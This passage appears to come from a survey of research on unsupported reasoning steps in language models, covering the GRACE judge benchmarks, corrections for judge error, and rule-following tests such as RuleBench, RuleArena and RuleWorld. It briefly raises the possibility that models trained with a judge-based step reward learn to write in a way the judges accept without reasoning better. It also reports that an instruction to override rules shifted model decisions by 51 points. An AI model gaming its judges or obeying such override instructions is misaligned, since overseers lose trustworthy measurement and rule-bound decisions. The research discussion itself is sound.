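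Their agreement on whether steps were supported was 0.82 by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

About 38% of the test steps were unsupported, judging by the average of the ten models' rates. Two annotators who each gave 38% of steps that label at random would agree 53% of the time (0.38² + 0.62²). A kappa of 0.82 therefore means that two trained annotators reading the same passage initially agreed on about 92% of steps and disagreed on roughly one in twelve. This agreement is much better than in REVEAL, although the labels and measures differ.

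### Eight kinds of unsupported step

Pham and colleagues developed a list of error types by having one model, Qwen3.5-27B, describe errors in free text. They grouped about 30,000 descriptions by similarity and merged the groups into eight types, four for each kind of task.

| Error type | What the text states | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| **Exam passages** | | |
| Reversed reasoning | A group must be united to influence legislation | Inability to unite is necessary for influence |
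| Wrong argument reading | An alliance fought against Napoleon | Napoleon belonged to the alliance |
| Rule violation | Berto does not go to Canada | Berto goes to Canada |
| Overreaching claim | Almost all advances in genetics raise ethical dilemmas | Every advance does |
| **Several documents** | | |
| Groundedness violation | Nothing about where a film director died | He died in Rome, because the film is Italian and the only embassy mentioned is there |
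| Contradiction | The French won the Battle of Borodino | The Russians won |
| Confusion | "Hogeschool" is a Dutch and Belgian term, and Finland uses another | Finland uses "hogeschool" |
| Evidence neglect | The Circus Maximus dates from the Old Kingdom era | The references do not mention when it was built |

In the test set, overreaching claims and misreadings of the argument each made up 34.4% of the errors on exam passages. Groundedness violations made up 46.2% of the errors on multi-document questions.

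The four types for exam passages do not fit rule-following perfectly, because they have no obvious place for an invented premise, such as the signature rule in the parcel example. Pham and colleagues separated the two lists because at least 98% of the errors that Qwen described in the exam datasets were failures of inference. PaLM, by contrast, often invented facts and rules on ProofWriter in 2022. But many of Qwen's descriptions were as vague as "the conclusion does not follow", which could also describe a step that relies on an invented rule. The small share of invented evidence in the exam datasets may therefore partly reflect how Qwen worded its critiques.

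Pham and colleagues also checked whether the list depended on the critic by repeating the process with Gemma-4-31B. Human annotators again merged the groups into the same eight types, but the frequencies were less stable. When the researchers sorted each critic's descriptions into the original groups, reversed reasoning made up 25.7% of the inference errors Qwen described but 13.3% of those Gemma described, even though both had read the same steps.

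### How often steps were unsupported

The human labels give these rates for the test set. The last two columns concern the much larger pool from which it came.

| Dataset | Unsupported steps in test set | Questions in pool | Errors found by Qwen in earlier sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 29.4% | 3,525 | about 6,700 |
| ReClor | 30.8% | 1,619 | about 4,200 |
| MuSiQue | 44.0% | 5,562 | about 12,500 |
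| 2Wiki | 49.0% | 5,000 | about 2,700 |

The test set consists of traces that judges found contentious, so these rates don't represent typical traces. A trace had little chance of being selected if every step was plainly supported or if it had an error so obvious that all three judges caught it.

The selection may also have changed which tasks look hardest. Pham and colleagues suggest that multi-document questions have higher error rates because each link between passages is another chance for a mistake. But 2Wiki, which has the highest rate in the test set, had far fewer errors per question than any other dataset when Qwen flagged them in the earlier sample. That sample was not random either, since it included every trace with a wrong answer and so drew more traces from datasets on which the models did badly. Even so, the reversal suggests that the order of the test-set rates may not hold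 generally.

That sample also allows a rough estimate of the rate in less contentious traces. For each of the ten models, it contained all the traces with wrong answers and 2,000 with right ones. If a third of the 160,000 traces had wrong answers, the sample would have had about 73,000 traces and, at four steps each, about 290,000 steps. Qwen's 30,000 flagged steps would then be about 10% of the total. The rate would be about 21% if a tenth of the answers were wrong, and 7.5% if half were. It would probably be lower still in the full pool, which has a smaller share of wrong answers than the sample. These figures rely on one judge's unchecked labels, but they suggest that the usual rate for these models is well below the 29% to 49% in the test set.

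Larger open-weight models generally did better. The three with 27 to 35 billion parameters averaged 23.8% unsupported steps in the test set, and the five with 7 to 14 billion averaged 43.7%. Gemma-4-31B had the lowest rate, 16.1%. Gemini 3 Flash had 30.8% and GPT-4o-mini had 58.1%. Each model contributed only about 44 traces, chosen for disagreement, so small differences mean little. Pham and colleagues used stronger models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, only as judges and did not measure how often those models' own reasoning steps were unsupported.

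### Right answers despite unsupported steps

Of the test traces with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. Two published examples show how this can happen.

In one case, Qwen3.5-27B had to name the main airport of the city where a footballer's team is based. The model connected the team to Stockholm by adding that the team comes from Bromma, a district of that city. This is true, but the passages did not mention it, so the annotators marked the step unsupported. The model's answer, Stockholm Arlanda, was correct.

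In the other, an exam passage stated that selling an item you *know* to be defective, while telling the buyer it is sound, is fraud. It described a seller who knew very little about the condition of a bicycle and assured the buyer that it worked. Qwen3-8B first wrote that the case fitted the principle. In the next step, it noticed that the seller had not known of the defect, and it went on to answer correctly. The first step still counts as unsupported, because the principle requires the seller to know of the defect.

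An unsupported-step rate does not distinguish between these two cases. It also cannot show whether either trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. A separate benchmark, FaithCoT-Bench, tests this.

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in small reasoning models that answer questions from a supplied passage. Unsupported content was more common in their traces than in their answers, so checking only the answers would miss much of it.

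### How well judge models find unsupported steps

Pham and colleagues compared judge models with the human labels using F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are unsupported, and recall is the share of unsupported steps that the judge flags. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with an average F1 of 81.46 out of 100. GPT-5.4 scored 78.53, Gemma-4-31B scored 77.46, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 45.76. For example, if 38 of 100 steps are unsupported and a judge flags 38 steps, 31 of them correctly, it misses seven unsupported steps, wrongly flags seven sound ones, and has an F1 of about 82.

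Naming the type of error was harder. Gemini's score fell to 72.08 on that task, and Gemma's fell to 58.50.

The judges would probably do better than this on typical traces. When three judges disagree on whether a step is supported, at least one must be wrong, so selecting a test set for disagreement guarantees some mistakes. Two of the models that helped select the test set, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, were also tested on it as judges, which puts them at a disadvantage against Gemini and GPT-5.4.

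A judge's performance also depends on its instructions. When Pham and colleagues removed the list of error types from the prompt, Gemma's F1 fell from 77.5 to 68.8 and Qwen3.5-27B's from 74.6 to 68.7. The list may help a judge notice errors it would otherwise miss. The judge may also simply learn from it what the annotators counted as errors, since they had trained on the same list. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

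Judging one step at a time, without seeing the later steps, had no consistent effect. It lowered Gemma's F1 by ten points and raised Qwen3.5-27B's by one.

Training helped small judges the most. Qwen3-8B improved from 49.56 to 71.21 after training on the traces the three judges had labeled. No people took part in the labeling, so any mistake the judges shared became part of the training data.

### Rewarding supported steps in training

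Pham and colleagues then used such labels to train models that write traces. They compared three versions of Qwen3 at each of three sizes: the original model, one trained with a reward for the answer, and one trained with a reward for both the answer and supported steps. For the last version, a small judge model trained on GRACE labeled which steps were supported.

The table gives the average share of steps in a trace that two larger judges, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, marked unsupported.

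| Model size | Original (Qwen / Gemma) | Answer reward only | Answer and step reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 32.3% / 31.8% | 36.4% / 35.2% | 25.4% / 25.9% |
| 4 billion | 22.7% / 25.7% | 22.3% / 24.4% | 21.3% / 23.8% |
| 8 billion | 21.7% / 21.6% | 23.9% / 22.5% | 20.9% / 20.2% |

Rewarding only the answer increased the share of unsupported steps in the smallest and largest models, even as their answers improved. Adding the step reward reduced that share at every model size and also improved the answers. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the answer score on multi-document questions rose from 53.2 to 60.2 with the answer reward alone and to 63.5 with both rewards.

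The effect is large only for the smallest model. For the other two, adding the step reward lowered the rate by 0.6 to 3 percentage points compared with the answer reward alone. The judges that measured the improvement were also closely related to those that labeled the data for the reward, and Qwen3.5-27B did both. Some of the gain may therefore come from the models writing in a way these judges accept. Human labels on traces from before and after training would show whether it does.

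The judges marked about 22% of the steps in the original 8-billion-parameter model's newly written traces as unsupported, half the average rate for models of 7 to 14 billion parameters in the test set.

### How a judge's mistakes distort a rate

Judges make two kinds of mistake. They miss some unsupported steps, and they raise false alarms about some supported ones. If *u* is the true unsupported-step rate, the rate that a judge reports is on average:

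reported rate = (1 − miss rate) × *u* + false-alarm rate × (1 − *u*)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. If it judged reasoning steps at the same rates, it would miss 30% of the incorrect steps and raise false alarms on 10% of the correct ones.

| True rate | Unsupported steps caught, per 1,000 steps | False alarms, per 1,000 steps | Reported rate |
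|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 21 | 97 | 11.8% |
| 10% | 70 | 90 | 16% |
| 25% | 175 | 75 | 25% |
| 50% | 350 | 50 | 40% |

This judge overstates low rates and understates high ones, with its errors canceling out at 25%, so it makes models look more alike than they are. A true rate of 50% is nearly 17 times as high as one of 3%, but the reported rate is only about 3.4 times as high.

A judge's F1 alone does not predict how far its reported rate of unsupported steps will be from the true rate. Suppose that 380 of 1,000 steps are unsupported. A judge that correctly flags 361 of them and wrongly flags 145 other steps reports a rate of 50.6%. A judge that correctly flags 271 and wrongly flags 14 reports 28.5%. Both have an F1 of about 81.5, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro on GRACE.

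If researchers know both error rates, they can solve the equation for the true rate:

*u* = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For the judge in the table, a reported rate of 11.8% gives a corrected rate of (0.118 − 0.10) / 0.60, or 3%.

Researchers estimate the judge's error rates by comparing its verdicts with people's on a sample of steps. When unsupported steps are rare, the correction is very sensitive to errors in these estimates. Suppose 3% of steps are unsupported and the judge's false-alarm rate is 8%, but the researchers estimate it at 10%. If the judge flags 9.9% of steps, the corrected figure is slightly below zero.

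Lee and colleagues' formula for the uncertainty shows how many human labels this takes. If people label 200 supported steps, and enough unsupported ones to estimate the miss rate precisely, the 95% margin of error around a true rate of 3% is nearly 7 percentage points. With 2,000 supported steps, it is about 2 points. If people instead labeled 2,000 randomly chosen steps and the researchers ignored the judge, the margin would be about 0.7 points. For rare errors, human labels on a random sample can be more informative than many more labels from a mediocre judge.

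GRACE's test set would be a poor source of error rates for this correction. Its traces are unusually contentious, so judges probably make more mistakes on them than on ordinary traces, which would make the correction too strong.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that correcting several models' results with one set of judge error rates can bias the comparison between them, and even reverse it, if the judge's error rates differ between models. Suppose 3% of each model's steps are unsupported, but the judge wrongly flags 10% of one model's supported steps and 14% of the other's, perhaps because the second model writes longer steps. If researchers correct both results using the average false-alarm rate of 12%, the second model will appear almost 7 points worse.

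The same can happen when researchers compare a model before and after training. If training on GRACE made Qwen3's steps shorter or closer to the wording of the passage, the judges might raise fewer false alarms, and the measured rate would fall even if the model's reasoning were no better.

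## Experiments that change which rules and how much context the model receives

Researchers can keep a problem fixed and change what the prompt supplies. For the 25 kg parcel, there are four main options.

| Input | What the prompt contains | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | The weight and the question | Recall or invent the courier's rules |
| Relevant rules only | Also the road rule and the form rule | Apply both rules |
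| Relevant rules with distractors | Also correct but unneeded rules, such as the one about liquids | Choose the right rules and apply them |
| Full context | The whole shipping policy, the order and the customer's emails | Find the rules and the facts, then apply the rules |

An experiment to measure how the input affects unsupported steps would count them on the same problems, first with only the relevant rules and then with the full context. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this. It uses a program to check traces on matched problems with and without irrelevant statements. But the program passes or fails each trace as a whole, so it doesn't give a rate of unsupported steps.

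Most other experiments that vary the input score only the answers. They can show that extra rules make a model less accurate, but not how many of its steps were unsupported or whether its right answers came with sound reasoning.

### Word problems with irrelevant quantities

Yang and colleagues generate arithmetic problems from a graph of quantities, similar to the iGSM problems Puduppully and colleagues used. In a simple problem, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, the Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and the model must work out how many Zion Markets the Science Park has. A distractor might be that the Engineering Campus has as many Zion Markets as T&T Supermarkets.

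The strictest score, step accuracy, is the share of traces in which every equation is correct and uses only quantities that the trace has already defined. Path accuracy requires the trace to include every needed dependency and no extraneous quantities, but ignores the values.

The most direct comparison used Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from 2024, trained on 30,000 problems. The model was then tested on problems with 2 to 15 steps, and on versions of those problems with added distractors but the same solution.

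| Distractors in training | Step accuracy without distractors | Step accuracy with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 35.9% |
| Few | 67.3% | 64.8% |
| Medium | 69.4% | 65.8% |
| Many | 82.3% | 78.0% |

When distractors were added to the problems, the model trained without them produced fewer than half as many sound traces. Most of its failures came from choosing the wrong quantities, since only 41.3% of its traces passed the path test. The model trained with many distractors lost only four points, so much of the drop depends on the training data. But the benefit did not grow steadily with the number of distractors in training, as training with a few gave worse results on clean problems than training with none.

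On problems with 16 to 22 steps, longer than any in training, the best of these models had a step accuracy of only 18.6% with distractors. A search in which a second model scored partial solutions raised this to 24.2%.

Yang and colleagues also prompted six models from 2024 and 2025 without training them. On five-step problems, raising the number of distractors from one to fifteen lowered the step accuracy of Grok-3 Beta from 43% to 19% and that of GPT-4.1 from 26% to 2%. If each trace had five steps and errors were independent, the error rate per step would have risen from about 16% to 28% for Grok and from about 24% to 54% for GPT-4.1. This conversion is rough because errors cluster and a model given more distractors may write extra steps.

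It also treats every failure as an unsupported step, which may be wrong. The definition of path accuracy is unclear about whether a correctly computed distractor quantity counts as extraneous. If it does, some failed traces contain only steps that are supported but useless, like InstructGPT's detours on PrOntoQA.

Final answers remained correct more often than traces did. Arithmetic in these problems is modulo 5, so a model that makes a mistake still has about a one in five chance of giving the right final answer.

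Yang and colleagues describe the error rate *E* as proportional to *m*^δ, where *m* is the number of distractors. They report that δ for Grok rises from 0.11 on two-step problems to 0.49 on five-step ones. The five-step exponent does not fit the error rates they report. Going from one distractor to fifteen would multiply the error rate by 15^0.49, or about 3.8, but Grok's rose from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.4. Distractors clearly raise the error rate, but it is less clear how this effect grows with the length of the problem.

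### RuleBench: no rule, one rule, then distractors

RuleBench, a benchmark by Sun and colleagues, varies which rules the model receives. Its questions come from six existing datasets covering family relations, harmful text, criminal charges, science, mathematical theorems and everyday inferences. Each question is asked with no rule, with the one relevant rule, with that rule and two random distractors, and with that rule and thirty random distractors. The seven models tested date from 2023 and 2024. The main results score only the models' answers.

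When the prompt contains no rules, a model has to generate its own, and these are often wrong. *Large Language Models can Learn Rules* (2023) reports a manual analysis of chain-of-thought errors in which incorrect rules account for 65% of the errors on CLUTRR, a dataset of family relations, and 81% of the errors on base-16 arithmetic.

Here is the accuracy of five of the RuleBench models at sorting harmful texts into six categories.

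| Model | No rule | Relevant rule | With 2 distractors | With 30 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.3% | 98.6% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 54.9% | 99.4% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53.7% | 99.7% | 99.2% | 80.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 39.6% | 95.1% | 77.9% | 82.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 20.1% | 99.7% | 88.9% | 72.6% |

The jump in the second column may not reflect rule-following, because each rule ends by naming the correct category. ChatGPT wrote each rule from the text and that category. When the prompt contains only one rule, a model can copy its conclusion without checking whether the condition holds. Distractors make copying harder, but a random distractor may also name the correct category, so a model can sometimes choose the wrong rule and still answer correctly.

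Family relations are a harder test because a rule's condition can be a chain of up to ten links (A has a sister B, B has a mother C). GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 82.70% with only the relevant rule to 63.49% with two distractor rules added. In separate runs without worked examples, it scored 53.92% with two distractors and 49.32% with thirty. GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 59.36% to 42.32% in the same runs.

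Rules did not help on the theorem questions, whose rules are long and technical. Most models did better with rules in English than in logical notation. On family relations with two distractors, GPT-4o scored 62.7% with English rules and 43.1% with rules in logical notation, though GPT-4-turbo did equally well with both.

### Choosing the wrong rule or misapplying the right one

Sun and colleagues had the models name a rule before reasoning with it, then used the named rule to sort failures into two types that an answer score can't distinguish. In a triggering error, the model chose the wrong rule, and in an execution error, it misapplied the right one. Triggering errors were common on family relations and criminal charges, where a rule's condition is complicated. Execution errors were common on harmful texts and everyday inferences, where the condition is easy to match.

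One published failure shows that it can be hard to distinguish choosing the wrong rule from misapplying the right one. The prompt gave three rules and asked how Susan is related to Jennifer. The model correctly named the third rule, whose conclusion was "daughter". It then traced the family links to Paul instead of Susan, used the second rule's conclusion, and concluded that Paul is Jennifer's daughter-in-law. Sun and colleagues count this as an execution error because the model named the right rule.

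All these failures come from prompts in which the researchers had replaced the rules' conclusions with wrong ones, which probably made execution errors more common than with ordinary rules.

Sun and colleagues found that adding chain-of-thought reasoning to the two worked examples in a prompt brought no improvement in most cases. They suggest that a plain chain of thought goes straight from question to answer, whereas choosing a rule requires trying each one against the case. Their problems also need only one rule each, so there is little need for intermediate steps.

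This result is specific to older models and short prompts. In *QMFOL*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested models on logic problems that require applying 5 to 20 rules in sequence. GPT-5.4 answered 97.4% of the problems correctly with reasoning set to high and 60.3% with reasoning off. DeepSeek V3.2 scored about 91% with reasoning and 76% without.

### Rules with swapped conclusions

A model that already knows the answer can give it without using the rule. To detect this, Sun and colleagues replaced the conclusion of each relevant rule with a random wrong answer and counted that answer as correct. For example, a family rule that should end in "aunt" might end in "grandson" instead. The table shows accuracy on family relations.

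| Model | Original rule alone | Original rule, 2 distractors | Swapped rule alone | Swapped rule, 2 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 82.7% | 63.5% | 78.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 81.2% | 65.5% | 37.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 95.5% | 63.8% | 98.5% | 43.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 77.6% | 37.8% | 71.4% | 13.9% |

GPT-3.5-turbo followed a swapped rule almost every time when the rule stood alone, as it would if it were copying the conclusion. With two distractors, every model did much worse on swapped rules than on the original ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that part of the benefit of rules comes from knowledge the models already have. The 27-point gap for GPT-4-turbo only roughly indicates the size of that part, because an absurd conclusion may also make a model less likely to use the right rule.

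On harmful texts, GPT-4o followed the swapped rule in 8.2% of cases when the prompt contained only that rule, and in 68.4% when it also contained two distractors. Distraction cannot explain this improvement, so something else about the prompts must matter. Finding out why familiar beliefs override rules would require experiments that vary the beliefs as well.

### Training a model to choose and apply rules

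Sun and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B to follow rules. Each training prompt contains a question *q*, its relevant rule *r* and random distractor rules *r*₁ to *r*ₙ. Training reduces the loss −log *p*(*a* | *q*, *r*, *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ), which makes the right answer *a* more probable given that prompt.

The training used a game with random strings of letters so that it wouldn't involve knowledge of any subject. For example, under one rule, if a string has an even number of letters, the output is the number of different consonants in it. A program runs every rule on every string to find which rules apply. After training on this game, the model's accuracy with two distractors rose from 40.4% to 42.9% on family relations and from 63.3% to 67.4% on criminal charges.

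Training on the family-relations dataset itself raised accuracy far more, from 40.4% to 89.5%. But a model trained on thousands of family stories may learn to work out family relations without the rules. Testing the trained model with no rule, or with a swapped one, would show whether it relies on the rules it is given. The small gain from training on the string game is better evidence of a general rule-following skill.

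### RuleArena: real policies in full

*RULEARENA* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the full-context condition because the prompt includes all the reference rules for the task. It contains 816 problems about American Airlines baggage fees, US income tax, and player transactions in the National Basketball Association (NBA). The three domains have 95 rules in total, which average nearly 400 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads) each, and a prompt can contain up to 20,000 tokens of rules.

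The benchmark scores the model's use of rules as well as its answers. GPT-4o reads each trace and fills in a form recording which rules the model applied and what it calculated. Recall is the share of the needed rules that the model applied, and application correctness is the share of applied rules that it applied correctly. The table compares GPT-4o with o1-preview, an early reasoning model, both from 2024. Their prompts included no worked examples.

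| Problems | Model | Recall | Application correctness | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, easiest | o1-preview | 88.8% | 96.8% | 54% |
| | GPT-4o | 61.6% | 86.2% | 2% |
| Airline, hardest | o1-preview | 85.5% | 95.8% | 21% |
| | GPT-4o | 54.8% | 81.3% | 0% |
| Tax, easiest | o1-preview | 100% | 99.2% | 72% |
| | GPT-4o | 100% | 96.5% | 42% |
| Tax, hardest | o1-preview | 97.6% | 91.4% | 19% |
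| | GPT-4o | 90.8% | 94.5% | 0% |
| NBA, easiest | o1-preview | 50.2% | not scored | 44% |
| | GPT-4o | 44.6% | not scored | 40% |

Models can apply most rules correctly and still get most answers wrong, because one missed rule can make the total wrong. They mostly missed conditional rules, which apply only in some cases. For example, the airline charges either the overweight fee or the oversize fee for a bag, whichever is higher. For a bag of 98 pounds and 64 inches, one model took the $200 overweight fee and the $30 oversize fee from the rules but charged their sum, $230, instead of only the higher fee.

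Similar rules caused a different problem in the NBA domain. A team whose payroll is below the league's salary cap may sign a player under one exception, and a team above the cap may use another with a higher limit. One model applied the second exception to a team below the cap and so allowed a salary of $12.8 million instead of $8.0 million.

A worked example raised GPT-4o's recall on the easiest baggage-fee problems from 61.6% to 88.5% and its accuracy from 2% to 32%. Without the example, GPT-4o therefore often failed because it couldn't work out how the rules fit together, even though the prompt contained all of them. Having GPT-4o write a program to do the arithmetic raised accuracy further, to 44%.

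The way traces are read limits how well these scores can detect unsupported steps. Zhou and colleagues report that the models never applied an irrelevant rule in the airline and tax domains, and attribute this to the clarity of those rules. But in both domains, the form that GPT-4o fills in follows the correct calculation. It has a box for the overweight fee but none for a fee that the model made up, so an invented rule would probably show up only as a wrong total.

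The NBA form lists every rule, and between 25% and 50% of the rules that models applied in that domain were irrelevant. Recall there is hard to interpret because the annotators listed every rule a careful person would consider, so a model that correctly dismisses a rule without mentioning it may lose credit.

### Is it the distraction or the length?

Adding rules also makes a prompt longer, and models may do worse on long prompts regardless of their content. Zhou and colleagues separated these effects by adding text to the easiest tax problems. They added either tax forms filled with zeros, which do not change the tax owed, or the same amount of meaningless text. The extra forms reduced every model's accuracy significantly, while the meaningless text made little difference.

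The prompt includes an instruction to calculate every blank field, so adding zero-filled forms probably adds calculations, each of which could go wrong. The experiment shows that the harm does not come from length alone, but part of it could come from these extra calculations rather than from distraction.

Zheng and colleagues use distractors that require no extra work. They define a rule as a distractor for a set of premises *P* if it shares terms with *P* and adding it doesn't change whether any conclusion is true, false or unknown. Taken literally, this definition is too strict, because adding a rule makes at least that rule itself provable, but it makes sense for conclusions stated in the original terms.

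Their generator makes a distractor either by replacing one term of a needed rule with a new term or by building a new rule around an existing term. The first method might turn "parcels over 20 kg go by road" into "parcels over 20 kg get a red label". A model could validly apply this new rule to a parcel over 20 kg, but the conclusion would not help it reach the answer. This makes the rule a more tempting distractor than one about liquids, which does not apply to the parcel.

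A language model translates each problem from logic into English and back, and a theorem prover confirms that the answer has not changed. The benchmark has 2,880 problems, with 576 at each number of distractors. It scores only the answers, and random guessing would get 33% right.

| Model | No distractors | 10 distractors | 20 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 98.6% | 98.8% |
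| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 98.1% | 97.4% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.2% | 92.2% | 87.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 92.4% | 91.0% | 89.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9% | 79.0% | 76.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 87.7% | 73.1% | 66.2% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 68.1% | 60.9% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.7% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

Twenty distractors barely lowered the accuracy of the best models of early 2026. Qwen3-32B lost 26 points, so Zheng and colleagues used it to test the effect of length. Twenty distractors add about 600 tokens. When the researchers instead took the original problems and added 600 tokens of text labeled as unimportant, accuracy was 75.7%, almost the same as without the added text. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from the content of the distractors.

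One of Qwen3-32B's traces shows how distractors can lead to an unsupported step. The premises of a problem about food implied that every food item is perishable. The model answered correctly without distractors. When fifteen were added, it didn't derive that implication, reasoned about what would happen if an item were *not* perishable, and answered "unknown". Some models instead corrected a wrong answer after distractors were added. An answer score reflects only the net effect of such changes.

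Models easily ignore meaningless filler but struggle to ignore rules that closely resemble the ones they need. Most of what surrounds a rule in practice, such as a customer's account of what went wrong, falls between these extremes. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) describes a test in which emotional stories accompany decisions that rules should settle. The stories shifted the decisions of two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, by −1.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −9.3 to +6.5, which is consistent with either no effect or a moderate one. In another part of the study, stories written to be as persuasive as possible shifted decisions by only 0.6 points, while an instruction to override the rules shifted them by 51. This study, too, measures decisions, so a story could have changed the reasons a model gave without changing the result.

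### Finding a few rules among thousands

A company's policies may contain far more than thirty rules. *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduced RuleWorld, a benchmark with 4.94 million rules. The rules are deliberately odd so that a model cannot guess them from general knowledge. Under one rule, anything happy will go to the forest, and under another, anything that enters a forest catches fire. Some questions need one rule, some need answers to several independent parts, and some need a chain of up to four hops. The benchmark grades only the final answer, which must match the expected one exactly, and not the reasoning trace.

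Here are the results for four models with 1,000 English rules in the prompt.

| Model | One rule | Several independent parts | Chain of 2 to 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0% | 86.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0% | 91.1% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 90.0% | 72.4% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 76.0% | 28.0% |

Chains are the hardest because a model can't look for the second rule until it has applied the first. GPT-5.5's 80% on single-rule questions is puzzling, since answering several parts correctly should be harder than answering one. GPT-5.5 scored 98% with the rules in logical notation, so the 80% may reflect the wording or the sample more than an inability to apply a rule.

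Yu and colleagues also gave Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.1 only the relevant rules for each question. Accuracy, averaged over eleven kinds of question, was between 74% and 90%. With 1,000 rules, the equally weighted average over the same eleven kinds was between about 46% and 67%. Finding the relevant rules is therefore a large part of the difficulty, but the models still failed on 10% to 26% of questions when they didn't have to find them. Those failures must come from combining or applying the rules, or from the format of the answer.

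Searching for relevant rules before the model starts does not solve the problem, because the search looks for rules that resemble the question, and the second rule in a chain may share no words with it. With 10,000 rules, Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly only 19.4% of the time using the best such search.

Yu and colleagues' own method, DynaRule, moves the search inside the model. As a language model reads, each layer stores a key and a value for every token. To help produce the next token, each layer compares a query with the keys and draws on the values whose keys match best, a process called attention. DynaRule turns each rule into one extra key and value and adds them to this store, so the rules don't have to appear in the prompt.

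The method then identifies the layer that is best at picking out rules. If α*ₘ* is the share of a layer's attention that goes to rule *m*, the entropy −Σ α*ₘ* log α*ₘ* is low when the attention falls on just a few rules. In Qwen2.5-7B, it was lowest at layer 23. Training teaches that layer to attend to the rules that each step needs. The model also learns to write a special search token before every step after the first, which triggers a new selection of rules. In the parcel example, the model would select the form rule only after concluding that the parcel goes by road.

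With 1,000 rules, DynaRule raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 30.3% to 84.8%. With 10,000 rules, it reached 57.0%, or 50.2% on rules absent from its training. Even with 10,000 rules, it ranked the right rules first in 86% to 90% of cases, so many of the remaining errors probably arise because an answer needs several correct selections and applications in a row. DynaRule also outscored GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 1,000 rules, but unlike them, it had been trained on RuleWorld.

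When Yu and colleagues removed the correct rules from a set of 100, DynaRule's accuracy fell sharply, often to zero, so its answers depended on the rules it received. The rules are so arbitrary that the model could hardly have guessed their conclusions.

### Removing a rule that the conclusion needs

Deleting a rule is more revealing when the missing rule is easy to guess. Suppose the prompt states that the parcel weighs 25 kg and that parcels sent by road need form B, but omits the rule that parcels over 20 kg go by road. It no longer follows that the parcel needs form B. A model that still answers "form B" has either supplied the missing rule itself, perhaps because heavy goods usually travel by road, or guessed the answer, perhaps because the prompt mentions no other form. If it supplied the rule, its trace contains an unsupported step, whether or not it states the rule. The rule about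 liquids is irrelevant here, so deleting it should change nothing.

Bao and Fu (2025), in *Less Is More for Multi-Step Logical Reasoning of LLM Generalisation*, deleted rules from problems given to three families of small models (BERT, Qwen2 and TinyLlama). All the models answered every unaltered problem correctly. Deleting redundant rules did not change accuracy, while deleting a needed rule reduced it to near chance.

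The meaning of that fall depends on the answer key. If the key keeps the original answer after the deletion, a fall to chance is a good result, because it means the models had relied on the rule and could not replace it. If the key changes to reflect the missing rule, the same fall means the models often failed to notice that the rule was missing. Bao and Fu describe the models as brittle when evidence is missing, which fits the second reading better. Under either key, the score is based only on answers. BERT, a Google model from 2018, normally outputs a label without written reasoning, so the result can't show what kind of step replaced the missing rule.

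Adding a statement that contradicts the premises reduced accuracy to exactly zero. Guessing would score higher, so the models must have erred systematically. But in classical logic, contradictory premises entail every conclusion and its opposite, so the right answer to such a problem depends on convention.

Bao and Fu also reworded rules without changing their meaning, for example by turning "if P, then Q" into "if not Q, then not P". A single rewording had little or no effect on accuracy. Combining two to five rewordings did not change BERT's accuracy and barely affected TinyLlama's, but substantially reduced Qwen2's. A model that needs a rule to answer correctly can therefore still be sensitive to how the rule is worded.

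Newer benchmarks specify what a model should do when information is missing. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) removes essential premises from school mathematics problems and tests whether models notice. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) covers 274 problems with missing or conflicting premises, and gives credit for asking for the missing information, answering conditionally or declining to answer. None of the models tested did well on all six kinds of alteration. In the parcel example, a good conditional answer would be "if parcels of this weight go by road, this parcel needs form B", which follows from the one remaining rule.

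## Rules that conflict with what the model already knows

If a prompt contains the rule that parcels over 20 kg go by road, a model may answer correctly by applying the rule or by relying on what it learned about heavy parcels in training. A counterfactual rule, such as one that sends these parcels by bicycle, distinguishes the two, because a model relying on its training is unlikely to answer "by bicycle".

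The gap in accuracy between rules that agree with a model's memory and rules that conflict with it can also be used to estimate how often the model answers from memory. A model that applies the rule 70% of the time and otherwise answers from memory will always be right when the two agree, but only 70% of the time when they conflict. The 30-point gap is the share of cases it answered from memory. Real gaps, such as the one RuleBench found with swapped conclusions, measure this share only roughly.

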